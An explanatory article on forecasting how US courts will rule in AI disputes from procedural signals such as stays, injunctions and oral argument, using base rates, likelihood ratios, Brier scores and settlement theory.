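# Forecasting Court Rulings on AI from Procedural Signals

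## Courts, procedural signals and the arithmetic of forecasting

Judicial forecasting means estimating how a court will rule. Lawyers do it whenever they advise a client, and the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1897 that, from the client's side, the law is little more than predictions about courts. According to *The Predictable Court* (Stiglitz, 2026), researchers have used computation to study judges' votes since the 1940s and 1950s, with most of the progress in the last twenty years.

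Procedural signals are one kind of evidence for forecasting a court ruling. They are public events before the ruling that may carry information about the outcome, such as a judge granting or refusing an interim request, an appeals court naming the judges who will hear the case, those judges questioning the lawyers, or outsiders filing briefs. The outcome that usually matters is the ruling on the merits, which decides the main legal question in the case rather than questions of timing or procedure.

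Forecasters can get signals long before a decision. In *xAI v. Bonta*, a challenge to a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, the trial judge refused to block the law on March 4, 2026, and the appeals court heard oral argument on November 18. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeals court had still not ruled ten days later, almost nine months after the trial judge's decision.

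### The course of a federal lawsuit

Federal courts in the United States have three main levels. A single judge presides in a district court. Appeals go to one of the courts of appeals, where a panel of judges, usually three, decides the case. Lawyers call most of these courts by number, such as the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. The Supreme Court, with nine justices, is the highest level.

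A suit starts when the plaintiff files a complaint in a district court. On July 27, 2026, xAI, the company that develops the chatbot Grok, filed one against Keith Ellison, the attorney general of Minnesota. The complaint challenged a state ban on "nudification" technology, software that adds realistic nudity to an image that had none, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, part of a tracker of suits against state AI laws, is a convenient guide to the early stages of a suit because so many of them fell within six weeks. A complaint is a weak signal, since a plaintiff may ask for anything. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups sued five leading AI companies to stop them from developing their technology further. The size of that request has no bearing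 on its chances.

Two days after suing, xAI asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that requires or forbids conduct until the court decides the case. It also asked for a temporary restraining order, a shorter-term order that a judge can issue within days. The judge refused the restraining order on July 31, the day before the ban took effect, because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. On September 4 the judge refused the preliminary injunction, mainly for the same lack of diligence, and added that xAI faced no irreparable harm and that the balance of harms strongly favored the state.

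Judges considering an injunction normally also ask whether the plaintiff is likely to win on the merits. The Minnesota order did not discuss that question, so the denial is only weak evidence that the ban is constitutional. In the California order of March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal treated the required summaries as probably commercial speech, which gets weaker constitutional protection, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. A database would record both orders as denials, even though only the California order contains a judge's early view of the legal question.

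Minnesota filed a motion to dismiss on August 19. Such a motion is a request to the judge to end the case at the outset, on the ground that the plaintiff has no right to bring it or that the alleged facts, even if true, break no law. Minnesota argued that xAI lacked standing, meaning an injury concrete enough to sue over, and that the ban was constitutional. If a judge grants the motion, the claim usually ends there or goes back for redrafting. A denial means only that the claim has passed a low bar, and it may still fail later.

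The two sides then jointly asked the judge to put the motion to dismiss on hold until the injunction ruling, and the judge agreed. The tracker lists this order as a "stay", but a hold that both parties want in order to save themselves work is no evidence of who will win. Forecasters watch for a different order, the stay pending appeal, which suspends a decision while a higher court reviews it. Judges grant it partly based on how likely they think the appeal is to succeed.

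If a case survives these challenges, the parties exchange documents and question witnesses. Either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial that a court can grant when the material facts are not in dispute. Otherwise the case goes to trial and final judgment, unless the parties settle first, as most do.

A party can normally appeal only after the final judgment. The main exception covers orders that grant or refuse an injunction, which is why several AI disputes reached the appeals courts so early. xAI filed its notice of appeal in Minnesota on the day it lost. Such an appeal, called interlocutory, concerns only the interim order. In the California case, the Ninth Circuit is deciding whether xAI should have temporary relief, and the constitutional claims will remain open whichever way it rules. A forecast therefore has to specify whether it is about the temporary relief or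 the constitutional claims.

On appeal, the parties first argue in writing. People or groups who are not parties may also submit written arguments, called amicus briefs. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, filed one in the California case on July 22, arguing that the public needs to know more about how companies build AI systems (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). The court also announces the panel of judges who will hear the case. Circuits differ in how far ahead of the hearing they release the names, and Stiglitz counts this timing among the ways courts control how predictable they are.

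The judges then question each side's lawyer at oral argument, often for less than half an hour. In the California case, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. She may have doubted the law, or she may have wanted to know, as judges ordinarily do, how far a principle reaches before accepting it. After argument, the panel affirms the lower court's decision, reverses it, or vacates it, which means canceling it and typically sending the case back.

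The loser can ask for en banc review, a rehearing by all or most of the court's active judges. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did so on October 13, 2026 after a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Its petition claims "questions of exceptional importance" and a conflict with earlier rulings, the usual grounds for such a request, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out. The panel had split 2–1, and a dissent is itself a signal at this stage, because it gives the other judges a worked-out argument for taking the case. (This dispute also skipped a step. Congress sends challenges to certain agency orders straight to a court of appeals, with no district court in between.)

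The Supreme Court, the last level of review, chooses nearly all of its cases and takes very few. A party can reach it sooner with an emergency application, typically for a stay, so signals from the Court sometimes appear while a case is still in its first months in the lower courts.

### Disputes that can change AI deployment

Only some AI lawsuits bear on which systems companies can build, sell or use. The most closely watched copyright case is the combined litigation against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The parties have asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial on whether training on copyrighted text is fair use (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The most closely watched procurement case is Anthropic's, in which the rehearing petition was still undecided as of November 20 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before.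 Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The leading case on AI agents, which are programs that act on websites for a user, is Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity. A district judge had barred Perplexity's tool from buying things on Amazon for its users. The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction in August because it found Amazon unlikely to win on its claim that the tool "accessed" Amazon's servers in violation of computer hacking law, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. The court rejected another attempt by Amazon on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

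Product liability is the least settled category. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in mid-November over allegedly deceptive safety claims and models that could endanger the public. Public nuisance is a different legal theory from product defect, but a win for the state could push a developer to make much the same changes.

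| Kind of dispute | What a ruling can change | Live case | Posture, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright in training data | Whether developers need licenses for what they train on | *In re OpenAI* (district court, New York) | Summary judgment requested in September; no ruling yet |
| Government procurement | Which models agencies and their contractors may use | *Anthropic v. Department of War* (D.C. Circuit) | Anthropic lost 2–1 in September; rehearing petition pending |
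| Product liability and related claims | The cost of harm, and safety duties | California's suit against OpenAI | Complaint filed in mid-November |
| Challenges to state AI laws | Which state bans and disclosure duties bind developers | *xAI v. Bonta* (Ninth Circuit) | Argued November 18; awaiting decision |
| AI agents' access to websites | Whether agents may act on sites whose owners object | *Amazon v. Perplexity* (Ninth Circuit) | Injunction vacated in August; ruling left in place September 10 |

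The number of cases against state AI laws may well grow. The Justice Department has created an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy of light national regulation. In April 2026 the department joined another xAI suit, this one against Colorado's AI Act. Its press statement did not mention the task force, but the law firm Jenner & Block writes in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that the president's directive may have prompted the move and that it could encourage further suits.

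### From base rate to probability

A forecast starts with a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in a class of similar cases. The forecaster then considers the specifics of the case at hand. Choosing the class is difficult. Morse points out that the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018, and infers that the full court will probably rehear Anthropic's case. To calculate a base rate, a forecaster would also need to count the comparable rulings that the full court let stand.

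The next step is to adjust for the signals, and the tool for that is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a signal appears before one outcome than before the other. For reversal and affirmance,

likelihood ratio = P(signal, given reversal) ÷ P(signal, given affirmance).

A ratio of 1 means that the signal is worthless. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, is simplest when one writes probabilities as odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

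odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio.

In an invented set of 100 appeals in which the losing side asked for a stay, 20 ended in reversal and 80 in affirmance, so the starting odds of reversal are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The court had granted a stay in 12 of the 20 reversals (60%) and 12 of the 80 affirmances (15%), so the likelihood ratio for a stay is 60 ÷ 15 = 4. Multiplying 0.25 by 4 gives odds of 1, which is an even chance of reversal when a stay is granted. Counting directly gives the same result, since 12 of the 24 appeals with a stay ended in reversal.

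The chance of reversal after a stay is 50%, the share of stays that led to reversal. The 60% figure is easy to mistake for this probability, but it is the share of reversals that had a stay. A refusal lowers the probability of reversal from 20% to about 11%, since 8 of the 76 appeals without a stay ended in reversal. The probability after a stay also depends on the base rate. With a base rate of 50%, the same ratio of 4 would give 80%.

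With several signals, a forecaster can multiply the odds by each signal's likelihood ratio in turn, but only if the signals are independent given the outcome, and often they are not. For example, a judge's identity and hostile questions at argument may both be evidence of the same long-held view, so a forecaster who multiplies by both ratios counts that view twice.

### Scoring the forecasts

Accuracy, the share of rulings predicted correctly, is a misleading way to grade forecasters when one outcome is common. In a hypothetical court that affirms in 90 of 100 appeals, three people forecast every appeal. Anna always puts the chance of reversal at 0%. Ben knows the base rate and always says 10%. Clara reads the signals and gives 20 of the appeals a 40% chance of reversal and the other 80 a 2.5% chance. The court reverses in 8 of the 20 and 2 of the 80. None of the three ever goes above 50%,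 so each in effect predicts "affirm" every time and has an accuracy of 90%, even though Clara can tell which appeals are more likely to end in reversal.

The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, does pick it up. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)².

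A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever the court does. On the 100 appeals, Anna scores 0.10, Ben 0.09 and Clara 0.0675. Ben scores well below 0.25 using only the base rate, without knowing anything about any individual case. A Brier score therefore means little unless one compares it with the score of a base-rate forecast on the same cases. Clara's score is a quarter lower than Ben's.

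Published accuracy figures need the same treatment, and they also depend on what the researcher counts. For the Supreme Court term that began in October 2024, Stiglitz reports that a language model correctly predicted 74% of the justices' individual votes and 82% of case outcomes. The leading aggregator of human predictions did better on votes, at 80%, but worse on cases, at 76%. Stiglitz advises some caution because the Court decides only around sixty argued cases a term, so the six-point gap in case outcomes amounts to about four cases. The Court also reverses well over half of the cases it takes, so always guessing "reverse" would be more accurate than flipping a coin.

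A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply, so about 75% of the outcomes given a 75% chance occur. Checking this takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of twenty outcomes a 75% chance and 13 occur instead of the expected 15, the forecaster may have been unlucky. A single ruling that was given a 20% chance is only weak evidence against the forecast.

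Calibration alone is also not enough. Stiglitz notes that a 50% win rate could come from a set of cases where half were certain to win and half certain to lose from the start. A forecaster who gave every case a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but useless, with a Brier score of 0.25, while one who could tell the two groups apart would score close to zero.

### Prediction without causation

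A signal can predict a ruling without causing it. In Stiglitz's model, Justice Clarence Thomas, who says little at oral argument, tends to vote for reversal when Justice Sonia Sotomayor criticizes the respondent, the side defending the decision below. The two often disagree, so her questions probably do not persuade him. More plausibly, a weakness in the respondent's case prompts both her criticism and his vote.

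A forecaster can use a signal that only correlates with rulings, but a litigant should be careful about acting on one. Even if winning sides attracted more amicus briefs, recruiting another thirty might only make a case look strong. Some signals do have direct effects. An injunction changes what a company can sell while the case runs, which changes the terms on which each side would settle. But when nobody knows why a signal works, the forecaster can't tell when it will stop working. A new justice or a change in how the court runs its hearings could make a ratio that held for years unreliable.

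## Base rates, settlement and which disputes get decided

The starting forecast for an appeal depends mostly on which court will decide it. In the term that began in October 2024, the Supreme Court reversed 44 of the 59 appeals-court rulings it decided, or 75% (Truscott and Feldman, 2025, *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term*). The courts of appeals reversed only 7.9% of the appeals they decided on the merits in the year to September 2025, according to federal judiciary statistics (U.S. Courts).

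### Reversal rates

The 7.9% figure is too broad for most AI disputes because it includes thousands of criminal and prisoner appeals. The table lists classes of cases that are closer to these disputes. "Private civil" means suits in which the federal government is not a party, excluding prisoner petitions and bankruptcies, so it includes a company's challenge to a state law. The times in the "private civil" rows also cover civil suits involving the federal government.

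| Class of appeal, year to September 2025 | Decided on the merits | Reversed | Median months, notice of appeal to decision | Median months, argument to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private civil, all circuits | 5,602 | 11.5% | 11.5 | 3.0 |
| Private civil, Ninth Circuit | 1,093 | 12.9% | 13.8 | 1.6 |
| Private civil, Second Circuit | 656 | 9.0% | 11.7 | 1.2 |
| Agency orders, all circuits | 2,454 | 6.2% | 13.7 | 3.0 |
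| Agency orders, D.C. Circuit | 86 | 15.1% | 17.1 | 5.7 |

These rates understate how often an appeal changes something. U.S. Courts counts a decision that affirms in part and reverses in part as an affirmance, so a company could win back half its case without the decision counting as a reversal. The totals also include dismissed appeals. Among private civil appeals that ended in a plain affirmance or reversal, the reversal rate is 13%. The tables have no separate column for rulings that vacate an order, such as the one that ended Amazon's injunction against Perplexity, so a forecaster has to decide whether "reversed" covers such rulings before looking up a rate.

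One unusual group of cases can also distort a court's overall figure. The D.C. Circuit's reversal rate for the year was 36.1%, more than four times the national rate, because it reversed in 153 of 176 criminal appeals. The court was probably vacating the convictions of Capitol rioters whom the president pardoned in January 2025. For a dispute like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, the useful figure is the 15.1% reversal rate for agency orders, though it is based on only 13 reversals.

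The Supreme Court's reversal rate is high mainly because it chooses its cases, while the courts of appeals must take any appeal that a losing party properly brings. Stiglitz explains that the justices rarely think a case is worth taking just to affirm the decision below. The Texas Supreme Court, which also chooses most of its cases, reversed in 75.8% of the cases it heard and decided in its 2025–26 term, according to Gibson Dunn's *Texas Supreme Court Statistics*.

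The 75% therefore applies only after the Court has agreed to hear a case. If, hypothetically, it took 2 of every 100 petitions, a party that had just filed a petition would have a 1.5% chance of winning a reversal. The reversal rate also varies from year to year. Overley (2026), in *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits*, reports that the justices found fault with circuit rulings less often in the term that ended in mid-2026. By The Texas Lawbook's count, they still reversed or vacated 8 of the 11 Fifth Circuit cases they decided that term. About 70% is a more cautious starting point than 75%.

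### Time to a ruling

The median civil appeal takes just under a year, but U.S. Courts reports a median of 30.4 months from the first filing in the lower court to the appeals court's decision. These medians change slowly. For appeals of all kinds, the national median from notice of appeal to disposition was between 9.7 and 9.9 months every year from 2021 to 2026, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals* profiles.

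Median times vary more between circuits than from year to year. The Ninth Circuit is slow to reach argument but then rules quickly, with a median of 1.6 months from argument to ruling. At that pace, *xAI v. Bonta*, which the panel heard on November 18, had about an even chance of a ruling by January 6, so the lack of one in early December was no signal either way. The wait may well be longer, because a new constitutional question about AI will probably get a signed opinion, and most of the court's decisions are unsigned. In the year to June 2026, each active Ninth Circuit judge produced about 8 signed opinions and 106 unsigned decisions, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. Court of Appeals Summary*. The unsigned ones are mostly short and dispose of routine appeals. Any appeal in the New York litigation against OpenAI would go to the Second Circuit, which had the longest median of any circuit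 that year, at 15.9 months for appeals of all kinds.

Truscott and Feldman found that the Supreme Court's average time from argument to opinion ranged from 92 days for Justice Sotomayor's opinions to 128 for Justice Gorsuch's. The Court can rule faster when there is an outside deadline. It ruled on the TikTok ban a week after argument, two days before the ban was due to take effect.

### Which disputes settle

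Courts rule only on disputes that the parties have failed to settle. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) offers the best-known theory of which disputes fail to settle. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains how the theory works and reviews the tests of it.

Each dispute is a point on a line that measures how far the defendant's conduct strayed from what the law allows. The legal standard is a fixed point on that line. The plaintiff wins every case at or beyond it, and the defendant wins the rest. Both sides know where the standard is but can only estimate where their case lies, with normally distributed errors. Each side uses its estimate to work out the plaintiff's chance of winning.

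The parties go to trial if the least the plaintiff would accept is more than the most the defendant would pay. When both have the same sum at stake, this happens if

plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate > (cost of trial − cost of settling) ÷ sum at stake,

where both estimates are of the plaintiff's chance of winning and the costs are those of the two sides together.

Suppose a claim is worth $1 million and a trial would cost each side $100,000 more than a settlement. The right-hand side is 0.2, so the parties settle unless their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. In a close case, the plaintiff's estimate of the case's strength might fall exactly on the legal standard, while the defendant's falls one standard deviation short of it. The plaintiff would put its chance of winning at 50%, and the defendant would put the plaintiff's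 chance at 16%. The plaintiff will take no less than $400,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $260,000, so they go to trial.

In a strong case, the two estimates might be just as far apart but well past the standard, the defendant's by two standard deviations and the plaintiff's by three. The defendant then puts the plaintiff's chance of winning at 97.7%, and the plaintiff puts it at 99.9% (percentages adapted from an example in Klerman and Lee). Any payment between $899,000 and $1,077,000 leaves both better off than a trial would, so they settle. The same misjudgment of the facts that causes a large disagreement about the likely outcome when a case is near the standard causes almost none when the case is far from it.

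Most cases that reach trial are therefore close. As the parties' errors shrink, the cases that still reach trial lie nearer to the standard, about equally on either side, and the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50%. This happens whether the law is strict or lenient and whether most of the original disputes were strong or weak. If a new rule favors defendants, for instance, the parties settle on different terms and different cases become close.

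Real litigation is far from that limit. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, and outside the United States it is often 20% or lower. If so many disputes go unsettled, the parties' errors can't be tiny, and win rates move only part of the way towards 50%. Priest and Klein took the settlement rate to be 99% because only about 1% of cases reached trial, but that counts as settled the many cases that judges end on motions such as summary judgment.

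Unequal stakes also affect how often plaintiffs win at trial. A defendant with more to lose than the plaintiff can gain will pay extra to settle and go to trial mostly when its defense is strong, so plaintiffs win less than half of the trials. An AI developer facing a copyright suit is plausibly in that position, since a loss would invite claims from other rights holders.

Private information can have the same effect. If the defendant knows what happened and the plaintiff does not, defendants who expect to lose accept the plaintiff's offer and the rest go to trial. In such models, win rates do not tend towards 50%. The economist Steven Shavell proved in 1996 that any win rate is possible, depending on the mix of parties. AI developers could therefore win a run of cases because those with weak defenses settled, in which case the wins would be a poor guide to how a typical training-data claim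 would fare.

### Tests of the theory

There is strong evidence that decided cases are not a random sample, but the direction of the selection varies between studies. Klerman and Lee describe a study by Studdert and Mello in which experts judged from medical malpractice files whether a medical error had occurred. Only 10% of the claims with an error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without one, so the stronger claims tended to settle. Klerman found the reverse in private criminal prosecutions of the thirteenth century, when judges for a time took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had already settled. Juries found 82% of defendants guilty in the cases that had not settled, but only 37% in those that had. Helland, Klerman and Lee found almost no selection in a set of New York contingent-fee cases.

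Support for the 50% prediction is weaker. Most studies find a different win rate, but that does not refute the theory where stakes are unequal or settlement is rare. Joel Waldfogel found win rates close to 50% in kinds of litigation where only about a tenth of cases went to trial, and wide departures from 50% where more did, roughly as the theory implies. Win rates also provide some information about the underlying cases, contrary to what Priest and Klein held. Plaintiffs in job-discrimination suits win less often during recessions, when people who cannot find new work probably bring weaker claims. A historical win rate is therefore useful to a forecaster, as long as the parties in those cases faced similar pressures to settle.

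Priest and Klein meant the prediction to cover appeals as well, but the figure there is 11.5%, far from half. One likely reason is that an appeal costs little compared with a large judgment. This makes the right-hand side of the formula small, so even a slight disagreement is enough to keep the parties from settling a weak appeal.

Stiglitz tested the theory on the Supreme Court's 2024 term using a language model's predicted probabilities instead of win rates. The average predicted chance of reversal was about 0.65, and few cases seemed nearly certain to go either way. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 fits the predictions and would put about one case in forty below 0.35. The averages ranged from 0.54 in criminal procedure to 0.69 in economic cases.

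Stiglitz concludes that the results largely support Priest and Klein, after allowing for the justices' preference for cases they want to reverse. That conclusion is too favorable to the theory, because a model that knows less than the parties will give middling probabilities even to cases whose outcome the parties could foresee, and it can do so while being well calibrated. Hopeless petitions are also missing from the decided cases mainly because the justices turned them away, whether or not anyone tried to settle. The finding is more useful to forecasters, who should rarely be very confident about a case the Court has agreed to hear.

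### *Bartz v. Anthropic*, from ruling to settlement

The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* prevented an appellate ruling that might have shaped the whole industry. Three authors sued Anthropic in San Francisco over the books it had used to train its Claude models. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) recounts that in June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that companies could train on books they had bought but not on pirated ones. Anthropic had downloaded books from two pirate libraries, and in July Alsup certified a class, which allowed the authors to sue on behalf of the other rights holders in those books.

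Class certification greatly raised the damages Anthropic could owe. Copyright law allows awards of $200 to $150,000 per work, so three authors with, say, ten books between them could have won at most $1.5 million. The final class list had 482,460 works. Anthropic would have owed about $362 million at $750 per work, the most common award in copyright cases, and about $72 billion at the maximum.

In the Priest–Klein formula, a larger sum at stake makes a trial more likely because the costs of trial matter less by comparison. Yet Anthropic settled within weeks. Alsup's ruling had probably narrowed the disagreement, since both sides could see that the piracy claim was strong. The formula also assumes that parties care only about the average outcome, but a company may pay a great deal to remove a small risk of ruin.

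Anthropic had asked the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal the class certification immediately. Both sides had finished their briefs on that request when they settled in August 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The Ninth Circuit never decided whether the class was properly certified.

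Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, in installments running to September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki. In return, the class gave up its claims over past downloading and training for the listed works. It kept any claims about the models' outputs and about Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025 onwards, so the payment is not a license for future training.

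A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the deal on July 20, 2026, about ten and a half months after the parties announced it. By then, rights holders had claimed payment for 91.3% of the works, and owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out on time. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have filed their own suits, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). Two groups of lawyers and one class member appealed to the Ninth Circuit in August, which may delay payment. Their appeals concern fees, payouts and eligibility, not whether training on books is fair use.

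The settlement sets no precedent for other developers, as The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* points out. Alsup's fair-use ruling still stands, but it doesn't bind other judges, and one on the same court criticized its reasoning within days in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

### The probability of no ruling

In July 2025, a forecast of whether the Ninth Circuit would overturn the class certification needed three outcomes: the court overturns it, the court leaves it in place, or the court never rules. The chance of the first is

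P(overturned) = P(court rules) × P(overturned, given a ruling).

Suppose a forecaster saw a 50% chance that the parties would settle first, and a 40% chance that the court would overturn the certification if it did rule. The forecast should have been 20% overturned, 30% left in place and 50% no ruling. Publishing 40% as the overall chance of overturning would have been wrong, because that figure assumes a ruling.

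Of the 10,766 private civil appeals that ended in the year to September 2025, 4,676 (43%) ended without a ruling on the merits, for instance because the parties settled or the appellant missed a deadline. The courts decided 5,602 individually on the merits and disposed of the other 488 by consolidating them with other appeals. Reversals made up 6% of all the appeals, about half the rate among those that the judges decided, so 6% is the better starting point for a newly filed appeal. If the forecasting question has a closing date, the forecast also depends on the chance that the court rules in time.

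The chance of a settlement can jump when a judge certifies a class or rejects a main defense. It usually falls after oral argument, because the parties have already spent most of what a settlement would have saved them. Disputes with a government can also end if the government withdraws the measure that caused them. If the Pentagon dropped its supply chain label for Anthropic, for example, the D.C. Circuit could dismiss the case as moot because there would be nothing left to decide.

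## Stays and preliminary injunctions

Judges often give the first indication of how they view an appeal when they grant or deny a stay. To decide, they must estimate the appeal's chance of success and weigh the harm each side would suffer during the appeal. A stay may therefore reflect a forecast of the ruling, a judgment about harm, or both.

### The tests for a stay and an injunction

The leading case on stays is *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, an asylum seeker from Cameroon, asked the courts to stop the government from deporting him during his appeal. The Supreme Court held that judges should consider four factors:

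1. whether the applicant has made a strong showing that the appeal is likely to succeed on the merits
2. whether the applicant will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, meaning harm that a later win could not undo
3. whether a stay would substantially injure the other side
4. where the public interest lies

The Court called the first two factors the most critical. An applicant needs more than a "mere possibility" of success, but the Court did not define "likely" as a percentage. Some appeals courts have expressly accepted chances of success below 50% (Marouf, Kagan and Gill, 2014, *Justice on the Fly*).

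To get a preliminary injunction under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a plaintiff has to show much the same things as a party seeking a stay. But a trial judge considering an injunction predicts who will win in that judge's own court, while an appeals court considering a stay predicts whether it will overturn the lower court's decision.

Only the first factor concerns the merits, and a request can fail on any of the others. In *Winter*, the lower courts had found that Navy sonar exercises were nearly certain to cause irreparable harm, but the Supreme Court lifted the disputed restrictions because the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed that harm. It never decided whether the environmental claims were sound. The Minnesota judge likewise turned xAI down mainly for its delay in suing rather than on the merits.

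For cases it has not yet agreed to hear, the Supreme Court uses its own version of the test, asking whether there is a "reasonable probability" that four justices will vote to take the case and a "fair prospect" that a majority will reverse. A stay from the Court is thus also evidence that it will hear the case.

Some stays carry no information about the merits. A party that loses a money judgment can suspend payment by posting a bond, and many courts treat this as a right, as Bayefsky (2022) notes in *Administrative Stays*. If an AI developer lost a copyright trial and posted a bond, the resulting stay would be no evidence of whether its appeal would succeed.

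### Sliding scales

Circuits disagree about whether strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another. Under a "sliding scale", an applicant who faces grave harm can get a stay by raising a serious legal question, even if the appeal will probably fail. Under the stricter, sequential approach, the applicant must pass each part of the test separately. When Marouf and colleagues wrote, the Second, Sixth, Seventh and Ninth Circuits used a sliding scale, the Third, Fourth and Eleventh had rejected it, and the others seemed to be moving towards rejecting it.

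This difference should affect what a forecaster infers from a ruling on a stay. In a strict circuit, an applicant needs a good case on the merits to get a stay, so a grant should be fairly strong evidence that the applicant will win. A refusal should be weaker evidence that the applicant will lose, because the application may have failed on harm instead. In a sliding-scale circuit, a grant should count for less because it may rest mostly on harm, and a refusal should count for more because a strong legal argument would have reduced the harm the applicant had to show.

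### Administrative stays

An administrative stay suspends a lower court's order while the judges read the filings and decide whether to grant a stay pending appeal. Bayefsky found that federal courts have no uniform standard for granting administrative stays. The Ninth Circuit has held that its administrative stays only preserve the status quo and are not a judgment on the merits, but Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting in a 2020 case about the census, would have granted one because he thought the government was likely to win.

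Administrative stays are meant to be short, but one Ninth Circuit administrative stay, in a case about homelessness policy in Los Angeles, lasted more than four months. A forecaster therefore has to check whether a stay is administrative, since news reports may just call it a "stay" and its length doesn't show which kind it is.

On August 21, 2026, Chief Justice John Roberts issued a one-sentence administrative stay that let construction of a new White House ballroom continue. A single justice issues such orders to give the full Court time to act (Vladeck, 2026, *245. Irreparable Harm, "Administrative" Stays, and the White House Ballroom*). Ten days later, the Court voted 5–4 to grant a stay pending appeal (Vladeck, 2026, *Bonus 247*). Only the second order showed how a majority of the justices had voted.

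An administrative stay may still be slightly informative. In a dispute over abortion restrictions in Texas during the pandemic, the Fifth Circuit issued two and each time later granted the state further relief. But a likelihood ratio of about 1 is a sensible default, and a forecaster usually loses little by waiting for the decision on the full stay.

### How often stays matched outcomes in immigration appeals

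A stay decision can be a poor predictor of the final result. In Nken's own case, the Fourth Circuit denied him a stay in a single sentence, then ruled in his favor on the merits after the Supreme Court sent the case back.

Justice Anthony Kennedy complained in *Nken* that nobody had given the Court data on how stays correlated with eventual success. Marouf and colleagues set out to collect that data. They gathered 1,646 completed immigration appeals, all filed after *Nken*, from the eleven circuits that hear them. They started with a random sample of about 100 appeals per circuit, then added more in which the immigrant had asked for a stay. They read the docket of each case because the usual legal databases generally omit stay orders. They counted any order sending a case back to the immigration appeals board as a win, and they included appeals that courts had dismissed on procedural grounds.

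The courts granted 26% of the stay requests, excluding those in the Second Circuit, where the government had agreed not to deport people while their requests were pending and the judges often never ruled on them. Immigrants who had asked for a stay won 82 appeals, and the courts had refused the stay in 39 of them (48%). The harm factor is unlikely to explain so many refusals. In asylum and similar cases, someone with a good case on the merits has usually also shown a risk of serious harm, yet the courts had refused stays to 15 of the 34 people who eventually won such cases.

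The study's percentages imply that the stay decision matched the final outcome in about three-quarters of roughly 1,000 requests. Always predicting that the immigrant would lose would have been right about 92% of the time. Stay decisions still had some predictive value, since about one in six immigrants who got a stay went on to win, compared with one in twenty of those who did not get one.

Marouf and colleagues count a refused stay followed by a win for the immigrant as a false negative, and a granted stay followed by a loss as a false positive. The likelihood ratios in the table are for a win by the immigrant and follow from their error rates.

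| Circuits | Winners who had been refused a stay (false negatives) | Losers who had been granted a stay (false positives) | Likelihood ratio of a grant | Likelihood ratio of a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding scale (Sixth, Seventh, Ninth) | 27% | 46% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Sequential or leaning that way (First, Third, Fourth, Fifth, Eighth, Tenth, Eleventh) | 67% | 12% | 2.8 | 0.8 |

As expected from the legal tests, a grant was stronger evidence in the stricter circuits, and a refusal was stronger evidence in the sliding-scale ones. But each row is based on only about 40 wins, so the ratios are rough.

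They also hide large differences between courts that apply the same legal standard. The Third Circuit, a strict court, granted stays to all seven of its eventual winners and only 15% of its losers. The Eighth Circuit refused stays to all six of its eventual winners. The Ninth Circuit granted 63% of requests but refused about half of the 15 people who went on to win, so a stay from that court was almost useless for predicting who would win. One reason is that it granted a stay whenever the government did not object.

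A missing stay request is no signal of the outcome either, since 43 of the 89 winners in the random sample had never asked for one. The government's lawyers were not much better than the judges at spotting strong appeals early. In 33 of the 44 cases that the government later asked to send back, it had first opposed a stay. Lawyers on both sides usually have to finish their research before they can see an appeal's strengths, and stay requests come earlier than that.

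### From immigration to other litigation

Stay decisions probably predict the outcome of an appeal better in AI disputes than in immigration cases. Immigration judges and appeals courts handle thousands of immigration cases, some applicants have no lawyer, and the courts rarely explain their stay orders. A technology company has specialist lawyers and is usually appealing a trial judge's reasoned ruling. Its appeal is also more likely to raise a new legal question that the judges will want to address in writing.

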